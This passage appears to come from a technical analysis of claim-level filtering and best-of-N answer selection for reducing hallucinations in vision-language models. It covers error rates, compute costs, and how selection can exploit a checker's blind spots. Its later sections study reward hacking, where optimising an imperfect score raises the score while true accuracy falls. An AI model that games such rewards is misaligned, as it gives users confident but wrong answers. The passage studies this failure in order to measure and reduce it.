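| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.5 | 0 | 85.2 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.6 | 0 | 79.4 | 11.6 |

The filter removed about seven true claims for every five false ones from LLaVA 1.5's answers. The threshold was 0.94, while true claims in the calibration set scored only 0.86 on average. In the pizza description, the filter kept just two of six claims and removed the true claim that there was a wine glass, which had scored 0.927. Newer models make fewer false claims, so a larger share of the claims the filter removes are true. With Qwen3-VL, it removed between seven and eight true claims for each false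 one.

Counting empty answers as error-free also lowers the reported error rates. Among the LLaVA 1.5 answers that kept at least one claim, the average share of false claims was 7.2% (5.4/0.75). CONFLVLM, an earlier method that scores claims with CLIP, had a reported rate of 10.2%, but 57% of its answers were empty. Among the rest, the rate was about 24%, so a user who saw only those answers would see a higher rate of false claims than the 17% figure.

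Random labelling errors make the filter stricter. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels, the share of empty answers rose from 25% to 54%, and with 15% flipped it reached 77%. The guarantee still held, but the filter left little text.

### The cost of checking every candidate

A developer could also apply RLAIF-V's rejection count directly to new answers and show the user the one with the fewest rejected claims. Yu and colleagues tested only the reward from DPO for choosing among answers. The closest method to using the rejection count is MRGD's detector-based coverage score. The computation required is one likely reason the count wasn't tested this way. With 16 answers of 12 claims each, a single prompt needs $16\times12=192$ calls to the checker, in addition to splitting all 16 answers into claims.

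| Method | Answers written | Scoring or checking calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the claims of one answer | 1 | 12 |
| Rank 16 answers by the DPO reward | 16 | at most 32 |
| Rank 16 answers by claim checks | 16 | 192 |
| The same, with four wordings per claim | 16 | 768 |

The checker produces only one word for each claim, while the DPO reward needs two passes over each whole answer. Detectors need much less compute than large vision-language models, so it is more practical to send them several queries per claim, as Ren and colleagues do.

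Answers to the same prompt also repeat many claims. The three descriptions of the mug contained 11 claims, which produced only seven different questions. At that rate, the number of calls would fall from 192 to about 122, provided the system recognises when two claims mean the same thing.

Claims in training data need to be checked only once, but ranking answers at inference time requires new checks for every prompt. If RLAIF-V sampled ten answers to each of its 16,000 instructions, and every answer had 12 claims, labelling would take 1.92 million checks. Ranking 16 answers per prompt would take as many checks after 10,000 prompts, and a popular service would receive that many very quickly. Claim checks at inference time therefore make more sense for a small number of important answers, such as descriptions for a medical record. A developer could also rank the candidates by the DPO reward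 and check only the winner, which takes 12 checks per prompt instead of 192.

### When selection exploits the checker's errors

More candidates help only as far as the checker can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose 80% of answers contain an error that the checker catches, and half contain one that it always misses, such as a plausible fork. If the two are independent, 10% of answers are fully correct. Selection succeeds when at least one of the $N$ answers passes the check, and half of the answers that pass are correct, so the chance that the chosen answer is correct is

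$$0.5\,(1-0.8^N).$$

This is 10% for one answer, 30% for four and 49% for 16, and it can never exceed 50%, however many answers the model writes. The fork appears as often as before, but the answer now has a perfect score.

In this example, selection only fails to remove the fork, because an undetected invention does not improve an answer's score under the rejection count. A score that rewards detail is riskier because every undetected invention can raise it. For example, MRGD at $w=0$ chose descriptions by a coverage reward alone, with no penalty for invented objects. Only 63% of the objects reported by the reward's detector on COCO images matched the labels. Choosing this way increased coverage by four points but raised the share of descriptions with an invented object from 49% to 73%. One of these descriptions added a train car, a bridge and several people to a picture of a hillside.

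Some checkers wrongly reject true claims. Detectors, for example, tend to miss small objects, so the more candidate answers there are, the more likely the best-scoring one is to leave those objects out.

Work on language models shows that selecting more strongly by score can eventually make the chosen answers worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward must lower true quality, and proposes tuning the strength of selection to stop before that point. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers, $N$, increased. With a more pessimistic score, accuracy kept rising.

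Yu and colleagues saw no such decline in their tests on LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat. But they measured this on Object HalBench, which covers only common objects and would not have detected an increase in wrong colours or positions. The DPO reward also misses the kinds of errors missed by the checker that labelled the training pairs, and choosing the highest of 64 scores makes those gaps matter more than they did in training.

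*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots, where an imperfect verifier chooses among possible actions. Softer selection, which doesn't always take the top-scoring candidate, and calibrated weights both reduced reward hacking in some conditions, but neither worked for every type of verifier error.
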